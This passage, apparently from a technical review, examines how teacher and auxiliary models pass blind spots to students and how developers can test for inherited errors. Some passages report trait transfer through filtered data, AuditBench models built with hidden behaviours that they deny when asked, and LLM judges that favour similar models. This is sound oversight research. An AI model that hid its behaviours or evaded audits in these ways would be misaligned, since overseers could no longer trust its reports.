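Most of these results come from convolutional networks, which build their representation of an image from small neighbouring regions. Transfer from a transformer to a convolutional network was much weaker. In a harder colour test, agreement was 60.8% for an independent student, 75.3% for one trained to match a convolutional teacher's probabilities, and 62.5% for one trained to match a transformer's. Adversarial images built for a transformer fooled independent and distilled convolutional students at nearly the same rate, between 21% and 24%.

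The students taught by transformers still became slightly more accurate, so a student can benefit from a teacher without acquiring its invariances. Ojha and colleagues suggest that current distillation methods can't overcome the differences in how the two designs process images.

Useful robustness can also fail to transfer between language models. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, report that students fall further behind their teachers on data unlike the training set. Their remedy adds a second auxiliary model, GPT-4.1-mini, which paraphrases each example without changing its meaning. Training then gives more weight to examples on which the teacher's answers are stable:

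weight = e^(−D/τ)

D is the average disagreement among the teacher's answers to the different versions, and τ controls how quickly the weight falls as D grows. On HANS, a language-inference test designed to catch shortcuts such as word overlap, one student's accuracy rose from 52.3% with ordinary distillation to 61.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The paraphrases without the weights gave 61.0%, so they account for most of the gain. But they also lowered the same kind of student's F1 score from 70.6 to 51.4 on the question-answering data it had trained on.

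A teacher's answers can be stable but wrong. If it overlooks the word "not", it may give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, and the example then gets full weight. To prove that the weights help, Kannangara and Dutta assume that the teacher's errors average out across paraphrases, which excludes this kind of systematic mistake.

### Why matching outputs can reveal an invariance

The students in the colour experiment never received the teacher's response to a recoloured picture. Ojha and colleagues explain the transfer geometrically. A label shows only which side of a decision boundary an image falls on, whereas the teacher's probabilities also indicate its distance from the boundary. If the student reproduces enough of these distances, its boundary must lie close to the teacher's, even where it had no training images.

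An invented example with two features shows how this works. Let x1 describe an object's shape and x2 its colour, and let the teacher's score be 2·x1, which ignores colour. A positive score means the first class. The student computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and trains on three images:

| Image | Shape x1 | Colour x2 | Label | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | first class | 2 |
| B | −1 | −1 | second class | −2 |
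| C | 1 | 0.5 | first class | 2 |

A student trained on the labels alone could rely entirely on colour, since x2 has the right sign for every image. A distilled student must match the teacher's scores. Images A and B require b = 0 and w1 + w2 = 2. Image C requires w1 + 0.5·w2 = 2, so w1 = 2 and w2 = 0. The student therefore learns to ignore colour, even though nobody recoloured any of the three images.

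The result depends on image C, in which colour and shape differ. If C's shape and colour were both 0.5, the teacher's score would be 1, and any two weights that add up to 2 would fit. The student could then match the teacher perfectly while using only colour. This may help explain why, in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026), students trained with simple distillation methods did little better than chance on test data when the training images contained artificial spurious correlations. A method that aligned the student more closely with the teacher's way of reaching its predictions still performed well.

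Ojha and colleagues tested the geometric account on handwritten digits. They trained the teacher on grey digits, digits with coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, but trained the students only on grey digits. They then measured how much each student's decision regions overlapped with the teacher's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Student | Overlap, coloured digits | Accuracy, coloured digits | Overlap, digits on photographs | Accuracy, digits on photographs |
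|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.42 | 72.9 | 0.47 | 56.1 |
| Matches probabilities | 0.67 | 91.8 | 0.59 | 67.9 |
| Matches a middle layer | 0.80 | 97.1 | 0.65 | 64.1 |
| Contrastive | 0.47 | 84.0 | 0.49 | 60.4 |

Students with more overlap were generally more accurate on the unfamiliar digits, as the account predicts. But any two networks that classify coloured digits well will have similar decision regions, however they learned, so the overlap partly restates the accuracy. The teacher and students also had identical designs, and Ojha and colleagues didn't repeat the measurement for ImageNet. The account doesn't explain by itself why invariances pass so poorly from a transformer, whose probabilities contain the same kind of information about distance. It also doesn't explain why matching a middle layer worked best for coloured digits but failed in the colour experiment on photographs.

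### More data does not remove the teacher's error

If a teacher is consistently wrong, a student that matches it perfectly is wrong in the same way. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) studied students and teachers that both use kernel ridge regression, a method of fitting smooth curves, where the teacher smooths too heavily. They proved that for some of these problems, direct matching leaves an error above a fixed level at every sample size, however the developer tunes the student.

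Their alternative, which gives the paper its name, has the teacher predict the student's errors instead. The developer compares the student's predictions with labelled data, refits the teacher to the student's errors, uses the teacher's estimates to correct the student, and repeats the cycle.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and the teacher always predicts half of whatever it tries to fit. A student that matches the teacher learns 5, and more data won't change that. Alternatively, the teacher can repeatedly estimate how far the student is from the right answer, and the student can move by that estimate. If the student starts at 0, it is 10 too low. The teacher estimates this shortfall as 5, so the student moves to 5. The teacher then estimates the remaining shortfall of 5 as 2.5, so the student moves to 7.5. The next step takes it to 8.75, and it keeps approaching 10. Yamamoto and Wainwright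 proved that, in the same problems where direct matching stalls, their method's error shrinks towards zero about as fast as any method's could.

The teacher in this scheme isn't frozen, and the corrections require true labels. The teacher must also respond at least weakly to the missing feature. If its design or inputs exclude colour, it will estimate every colour-related error as zero, so the student will never receive a correction for those errors. A teacher that had only learned to ignore colour might learn to use it when refitted to the student's errors.

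Yamamoto and Wainwright also compared the methods on photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, using deliberately small teachers. The students had to classify blurred or pixelated versions of the photographs. Direct matching did slightly better when the corruption was mild, and the alternative did better when the corruption was severe.

Researchers can also collect human labels for the inputs where the teacher helps least. In *PCoreSet*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used models such as CLIP as teachers for image classifiers trained with few labels. The teachers' predicted probabilities fell into a limited number of clusters, and so did the students'. Kang and colleagues proved that if the true labels have weight λ in training and the teacher has weight 1 − λ, a cluster of radius r in the teacher's predictions becomes clusters in the student's predictions with radius (1 − λ)·r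 plus the student's fitting error. Their method therefore requests labels for images whose predictions are far from those of images already labelled. It was the only selection method they tested that consistently beat choosing images at random.

### Students that surpass their teachers

A teacher's accuracy doesn't set an upper limit on the student's. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained image models to predict a teacher's internal representation of hidden patches from the visible ones. In this kind of training, the teacher is normally a moving average of the student, so the two change together. Xie and Alanwar instead froze a finished teacher and trained students from scratch.

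Xie and Alanwar measured quality by training a linear classifier on each model's representations. The frozen teacher scored 61.4%. Its students scored 67.3% when the hidden patches were scattered at random and 68.8% when they formed four blocks. With a moving teacher, the scores had been only 42.1% for scattered patches and 61.2% for blocks. Their explanation is that a student can fill in scattered patches from nearby colours and textures, and a moving teacher then drifts towards these simple features too, while a frozen teacher can't.

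The experiment used one teacher and two runs per kind of mask. The students benefited from the teacher's 300 passes through the data as well as their own 300, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of models trained once. But the result is consistent with *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), in which small frozen teachers trained with little compute produced strong video models.

Neither result shows that the students avoided their teachers' blind spots. Ojha and colleagues' shape experiment suggests that a student can surpass its teacher and still inherit a bias. The student with the high distillation weight was 1.3 points more accurate than its teacher, but its reliance on shape had more than doubled.

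### Traits that pass through filtered data

Developers often train a student on text that a teacher has written, and they may filter that text first. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait even when the text has no visible connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They then trained a second copy of the model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" When the teacher had been told to love wolves, the share of answers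 naming wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

The filter worked as designed, and every answer it kept contained only numbers. But the instruction had slightly changed which numbers the teacher chose. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the tokens where the teacher's and student's predictions differ, and masking the loss on those tokens eliminated it. A filter that searches for words about wolves can't identify those tokens.

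The effect is fragile, however. It appeared when Nief and colleagues trained the student with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains matrices added to them. It was weak when these matrices were very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The student that had named wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when it was trained with the usual Qwen prompt but tested without a system prompt. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains customers' versions of those models, so the role of LoRA there is unknown.

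*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A developer could reduce the risk by using a teacher from a different family. Testing the student only for the teacher's known trait isn't enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also acquire related traits. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour is emerald might make its student more likely to name a similar colour.

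## Tests that expose an inherited blind spot

A test can miss an inherited blind spot if the auxiliary model helped build or grade the test. In the earlier example, a language model's lists omitted warnings about side effects. If the same language model also grades the answers that the reward model prefers, it gives full marks to answers without warnings, and the results don't show the mistake.

Using a close relative of the auxiliary model as the judge can hide the mistake almost as well as using the auxiliary model itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had language models mark one another's answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions,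 which do have a key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The two formats aren't strictly comparable, but the judge ranked the models in the wrong order. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

A useful test needs ground truth that doesn't come from the auxiliary model, such as human labels or a cue that the developers planted. The choice of test cases also matters, because *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a bias correction can go from helping a policy to harming it while results on a fixed audit set stay the same.

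### Retraining with a different mask

The most direct test keeps the data and training settings fixed and changes only the mask. Developers train one model with the auxiliary model's mask, another with a perfect (oracle) mask and a third with no mask, then compare them on the true task. The gap between the first two measures how much the auxiliary model's errors reduce performance. In Masked IRL, for example, GPT-4o's masks provided about three-quarters of the benefit of perfect ones. Each version needs several training runs, because results also vary between runs with the same mask.

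An oracle mask requires knowing what is truly relevant, which developers usually know only in simulations or for a small labelled sample. A rare blind spot may hardly appear in such a sample. It may also barely affect the average, so the comparison should be made separately for different kinds of input.

A developer can test for an inherited blind spot without an oracle mask by retraining with a different auxiliary model. If the trained model fails on some kind of input under the first auxiliary model but not the second, the first one's instructions are the likely cause. The independent students in the distillation experiments offered a similar comparison by showing what a network learns with no teacher. But if both versions fail on the same inputs, the developer can't tell whether the auxiliary models share a mistake or the inputs are hard.

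### Edits that should change the answer

Developers often test an invariance by changing an irrelevant feature and counting how often the output changes. A model that ignores its whole input would pass this test. Developers also need to test cases where the right answer depends on a feature that the auxiliary model marked irrelevant. Changing the feature in these cases should change the output. For instance, deleting a necessary warning from a medical answer should lower a reward model's score.

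The kind of edit also matters. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, trained neural networks on a problem with exact answers. Given a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links, the network must find the set of links with the lowest total weight that keeps all the points connected. Invariance training encouraged the network to give the same answer for the original links when a second graph was attached by a single link. This attachment can't change which of the original links belong in the answer, because it creates no new loop through them.

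They then tested two edits that do change the right answer. One attaches the second graph with two links, which creates a new loop and can remove an original link from the lowest-weight set. The other attaches nothing but lowers the weight of an original link until it belongs in the set. They used a conventional algorithm to confirm that the right answer had changed in every case. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the network changed its answer, averaged over three training runs. For these two edits, the percentage includes only changes to the affected links.

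| Training | One-link attachment (should be 0) | Two-link attachment (should be 100) | Altered weight (should be 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| One-link attachments added to the training data | 0.94 | 76.9 | 99.6 |
| The same, with an invariance penalty (λ = 10) | 0.56 | 68.9 | 99.5 |
| Invariance penalty without the added labels (λ = 10) | 0.52 | 66.0 | 99.5 |
| Penalty on internal representations (λ = 1) | 2.02 | 79.0 | 99.5 |

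Accuracy on unedited graphs barely changed. A developer who tested only altered weights would conclude that invariance training had made the network more stable with no drawback. The two-link test shows that the network had become less responsive to attached graphs in general, including those that matter. The training used no auxiliary model, and the instruction to ignore one-link attachments was provably correct, so a network can learn to ignore too much even when the marks it learns from are correct.

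Dong and Qin recommend testing with edits that change the answer but have the same form as the training edits. They acknowledge that their two tests also differ in other ways. For example, the two-link attachments use unusually light links, so the experiment doesn't isolate why one test detected the loss and the other missed it. The loss was avoidable. When they divided each graph so that every loop lay within one part and ran the ordinarily trained network on each part separately, the unwanted changes disappeared and the response to two-link attachments was 98.1%.

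Few tasks allow this kind of proof. For a medical answer or a photograph, a person has to confirm that the edit changes the correct answer, and the test covers only features that someone thought to edit.

### Planting a known cue

Developers can also plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and see whether an audit finds it. They need to confirm this because the model may not learn the cue, which would leave the audit nothing to find.

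Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes switched more than 85% of them to the cue's class. They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend each of a set of dog-breed classifiers. Some participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, such as a saliency map, and others saw only the predictions.

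Participants who didn't know what cues to look for gave the faulty networks a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The median fell to 2 only when participants knew about the possible cues and used a method that measures how much a network depends on a named concept. Saliency maps also often highlighted a planted cue in networks that didn't rely on it.

Newer audits can identify a cue that nobody specified in advance. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained five sound classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always occurred with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five learned to use the second sound as a shortcut. For example, the liquid-sound classifier had a recall of 0.85 when a woman's speech accompanied the target and 0.58 when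 it didn't. The audit isolated the moments that most affected each decision, used six audio-language models to describe them, and kept any concept that appeared in the descriptions from at least three models.

The method clearly named three of the four shortcuts, and none of the three appeared when it examined classifiers trained without the companion sounds. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it reported only a "continuous sound". One of the six models found every expected concept on its own, apparently including the wind, but the rule that three models must agree removed that finding. Requiring agreement filters out invented sounds, but it can also discard a correct observation that most models miss.

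Success with planted cues may not carry over to natural ones. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an audit of the criteria behind preference judgments. The audit caught a planted token even when the criterion disguised it, and flagged none of 112 genuine quality criteria. But its statistical checks flagged only 6 of 68 other criteria known to be irrelevant. To catch the rest, the audit needed a separate judgment of what each criterion measured.

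The way developers plant a behaviour also affects how easily an audit finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, that they don't admit to when asked. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations.

Most of these experiments plant something the model should ignore. To look for a wrongly ignored feature, a developer would have to plant a cue that determines the answer in some cases and check whether the auxiliary model marks it as relevant.

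### Fitting a fresh probe

A model's activations may still contain information about a feature that no longer affects its output. To test for this, developers freeze the trained model, record its activations on many inputs, and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from those activations. If the probe beats chance on new inputs, the activations still contain the information.

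*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) shows that the probe has to be new. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets without encoding the author's race, using dialect as a stand-in for race. They also trained a classifier to predict race from the network's activations, while training the network to make that classifier fail. The classifier's final accuracy was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%, so the race information seemed to be gone.

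A fresh classifier with the same design, trained on the finished network's activations, predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, compared with 64.5% when nothing had been done to hide race. On tweets that had played no part in the network's training, it reached 59.7%. The network had removed some of the information, but it had also learned to defeat the particular classifier it was trained against. In tests that tried to hide race, gender or age from a network with a different task, fresh classifiers scored between 57.3% and 63.1%.

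The probe's data must be balanced. If 80% of positive tweets came from men and 80% of negative tweets from women, a probe could predict gender from sentiment alone. Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained and tested their probes on data in which gender and sentiment were unrelated.

If an auxiliary model has wrongly marked a feature irrelevant, probing the trained model can indicate how hard the damage is to repair. If the late layers still contain the feature, refitting only the last layer on correctly labelled examples may restore its use. However, a probe can detect a feature that the model doesn't use in its answers, or miss one that a larger probe might find. Developers also need to know which feature to look for and have labels for it.

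### Inputs that only the model confuses

Another test can reveal an invariance that nobody has named. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations in a model as a natural input. To make metamers, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, recorded a network's activations for a photograph at one stage of processing, then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until its activations at that stage matched. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than for two random photographs and the network assigned it to the same class as the original photograph.

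People then sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For all ten standard image networks in the main experiments, people recognised fewer of the metamers matched at later stages, and their accuracy was close to chance at the latest stages. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as easily as the original photographs. Results were similar for two speech-recognition networks, where people had to choose among 793 words.

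Most of these invariances were specific to a single network. Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers generated from a standard network's late layers, and the metamers they did recognise were also the ones people recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers matched to several networks at once can look natural, probably because doing so removes the invariances peculiar to each network.

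This suggests a way to look for inheritance, though these studies didn't test it. A developer could make metamers for the trained model and run them through the auxiliary model. If the auxiliary model treats them as equivalent to the originals but people and unrelated models don't, the trained model may have inherited the invariance.

Passing the test means little by itself because, as Feather and colleagues point out, a model that merely copied its input would pass, with metamers identical to the originals. Failing doesn't show that a blind spot matters in practice, since noise-like images rarely occur in use. The search for metamers can also miss invariances. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search and found inputs much further from the original that the network still treated as equivalent.

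Small changes to real images give a more realistic version of the test. Tramèr and colleagues made the altered digits described earlier by hand, and a certified classifier agreed with people on only 12% of them. They also used a program to find the closest training image of a different digit and use it to alter the original within the same limit. The automated changes altered people's judgment of the digit in 37% of cases, compared with 88% for the handmade ones. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the automated images, so an audit using only the program would have made the blind spot look much smaller.

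### Auditing the disagreements

Human checks are expensive, and random ones rarely hit a small blind spot. In this invented example, a trained model is right on 90% of ordinary inputs. It has inherited a blind spot that covers 2% of all inputs, and is right on only 50% of those. Its average accuracy is:

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 50% = 89.2%

The average has fallen by only 0.8 points. If a developer checks 500 random outputs, about 10 will come from the blind spot, and about 5 of those will be wrong. The sample will contain about 54 errors instead of 50. Chance typically moves that number by about 7, so the developer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

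A second auxiliary model can help the developer choose which inputs to check. Suppose the two auxiliary models disagree about relevance on 5% of inputs, and these include three quarters of the 2% that are affected. Affected inputs then make up 30% of the disagreements, so checking 500 disagreements would cover about 150 of them. If accuracy on the other disagreements is 90%, the checks will reveal about 110 errors, more than twice the usual number. Finding 150 affected inputs by random sampling would take about 7,500 checks. Collecting 500 disagreements requires running both auxiliary models on about 10,000 inputs, but no human labels.

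The method fails when both auxiliary models share the blind spot. They then give the same wrong mark on the affected inputs, which count as agreements, so nobody checks them. With the disagreement rate held at 5%, the yield depends on how many of the affected inputs the models disagree about:

| Share of affected inputs with a disagreement | Affected cases in 500 checks |
|---|---|
| 75% | 150 |
| 40% | 80 |
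| 5% | 10 |
| 0% | 0 |

At 5%, checking disagreements is no better than checking at random. At 0% it is worse, because the developer spends the whole budget outside the blind spot and may conclude that the auxiliary model is sound. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen agreements gives at least a small chance of finding a shared mistake.

### Measuring shared mistakes

With a labelled sample, developers can measure how far two models' mistakes overlap before relying on their disagreements. One measure, called error consistency, starts with the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong. It then corrects for the overlap expected by chance:

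error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

If two models with 90% accuracy made errors independently, they would both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, for an expected overlap of 82%. If they are instead both right on 87% and both wrong on 7%, the observed overlap is 94%, and the error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. A value of 0 would mean no more overlap than chance, and 1 would mean they always fail together.

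This measure treats two different wrong answers as the same mistake. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a version, CAPA, that counts different wrong answers as a disagreement and also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. Measured by CAPA, language models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have grown more capable.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied cases in which two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a false claim at the rate:

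p1·p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))

Suppose one model errs on 10% of false claims and the other on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of false claims, so disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, both are wrong on 2.3%, and disagreement exposes only about half of those mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues measured worse results than that when they tested 15 open language models on five datasets, using probes to extract each model's verdict from its activations. The average correlation was 0.28 for one kind of probe, and disagreement between the two models in a pair exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. At that rate, the 500 checks in the audit example would contain 80 affected cases instead of 150.

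Choosing a model from another family had limited benefit. With the same kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, shared acceptance was slightly higher across families. Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

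Adding more models brings little extra independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

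All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and the sample deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

Developers can detect some shared mistakes without labels. Gorbett and colleagues present two opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one must be true, so if both models accept both claims, the developer knows they share an error without knowing which claim is false. To test an auxiliary model, a developer might present the claims that the laptop's position matters for an instruction and that it doesn't.

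Contradictions reveal only some of the models' shared errors. They accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in direct answers, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is wrong but consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that when both models do this, their unlabelled verdicts cannot be distinguished from agreement on the truth. Finding such a mistake requires outside evidence about cases on which the models agree.
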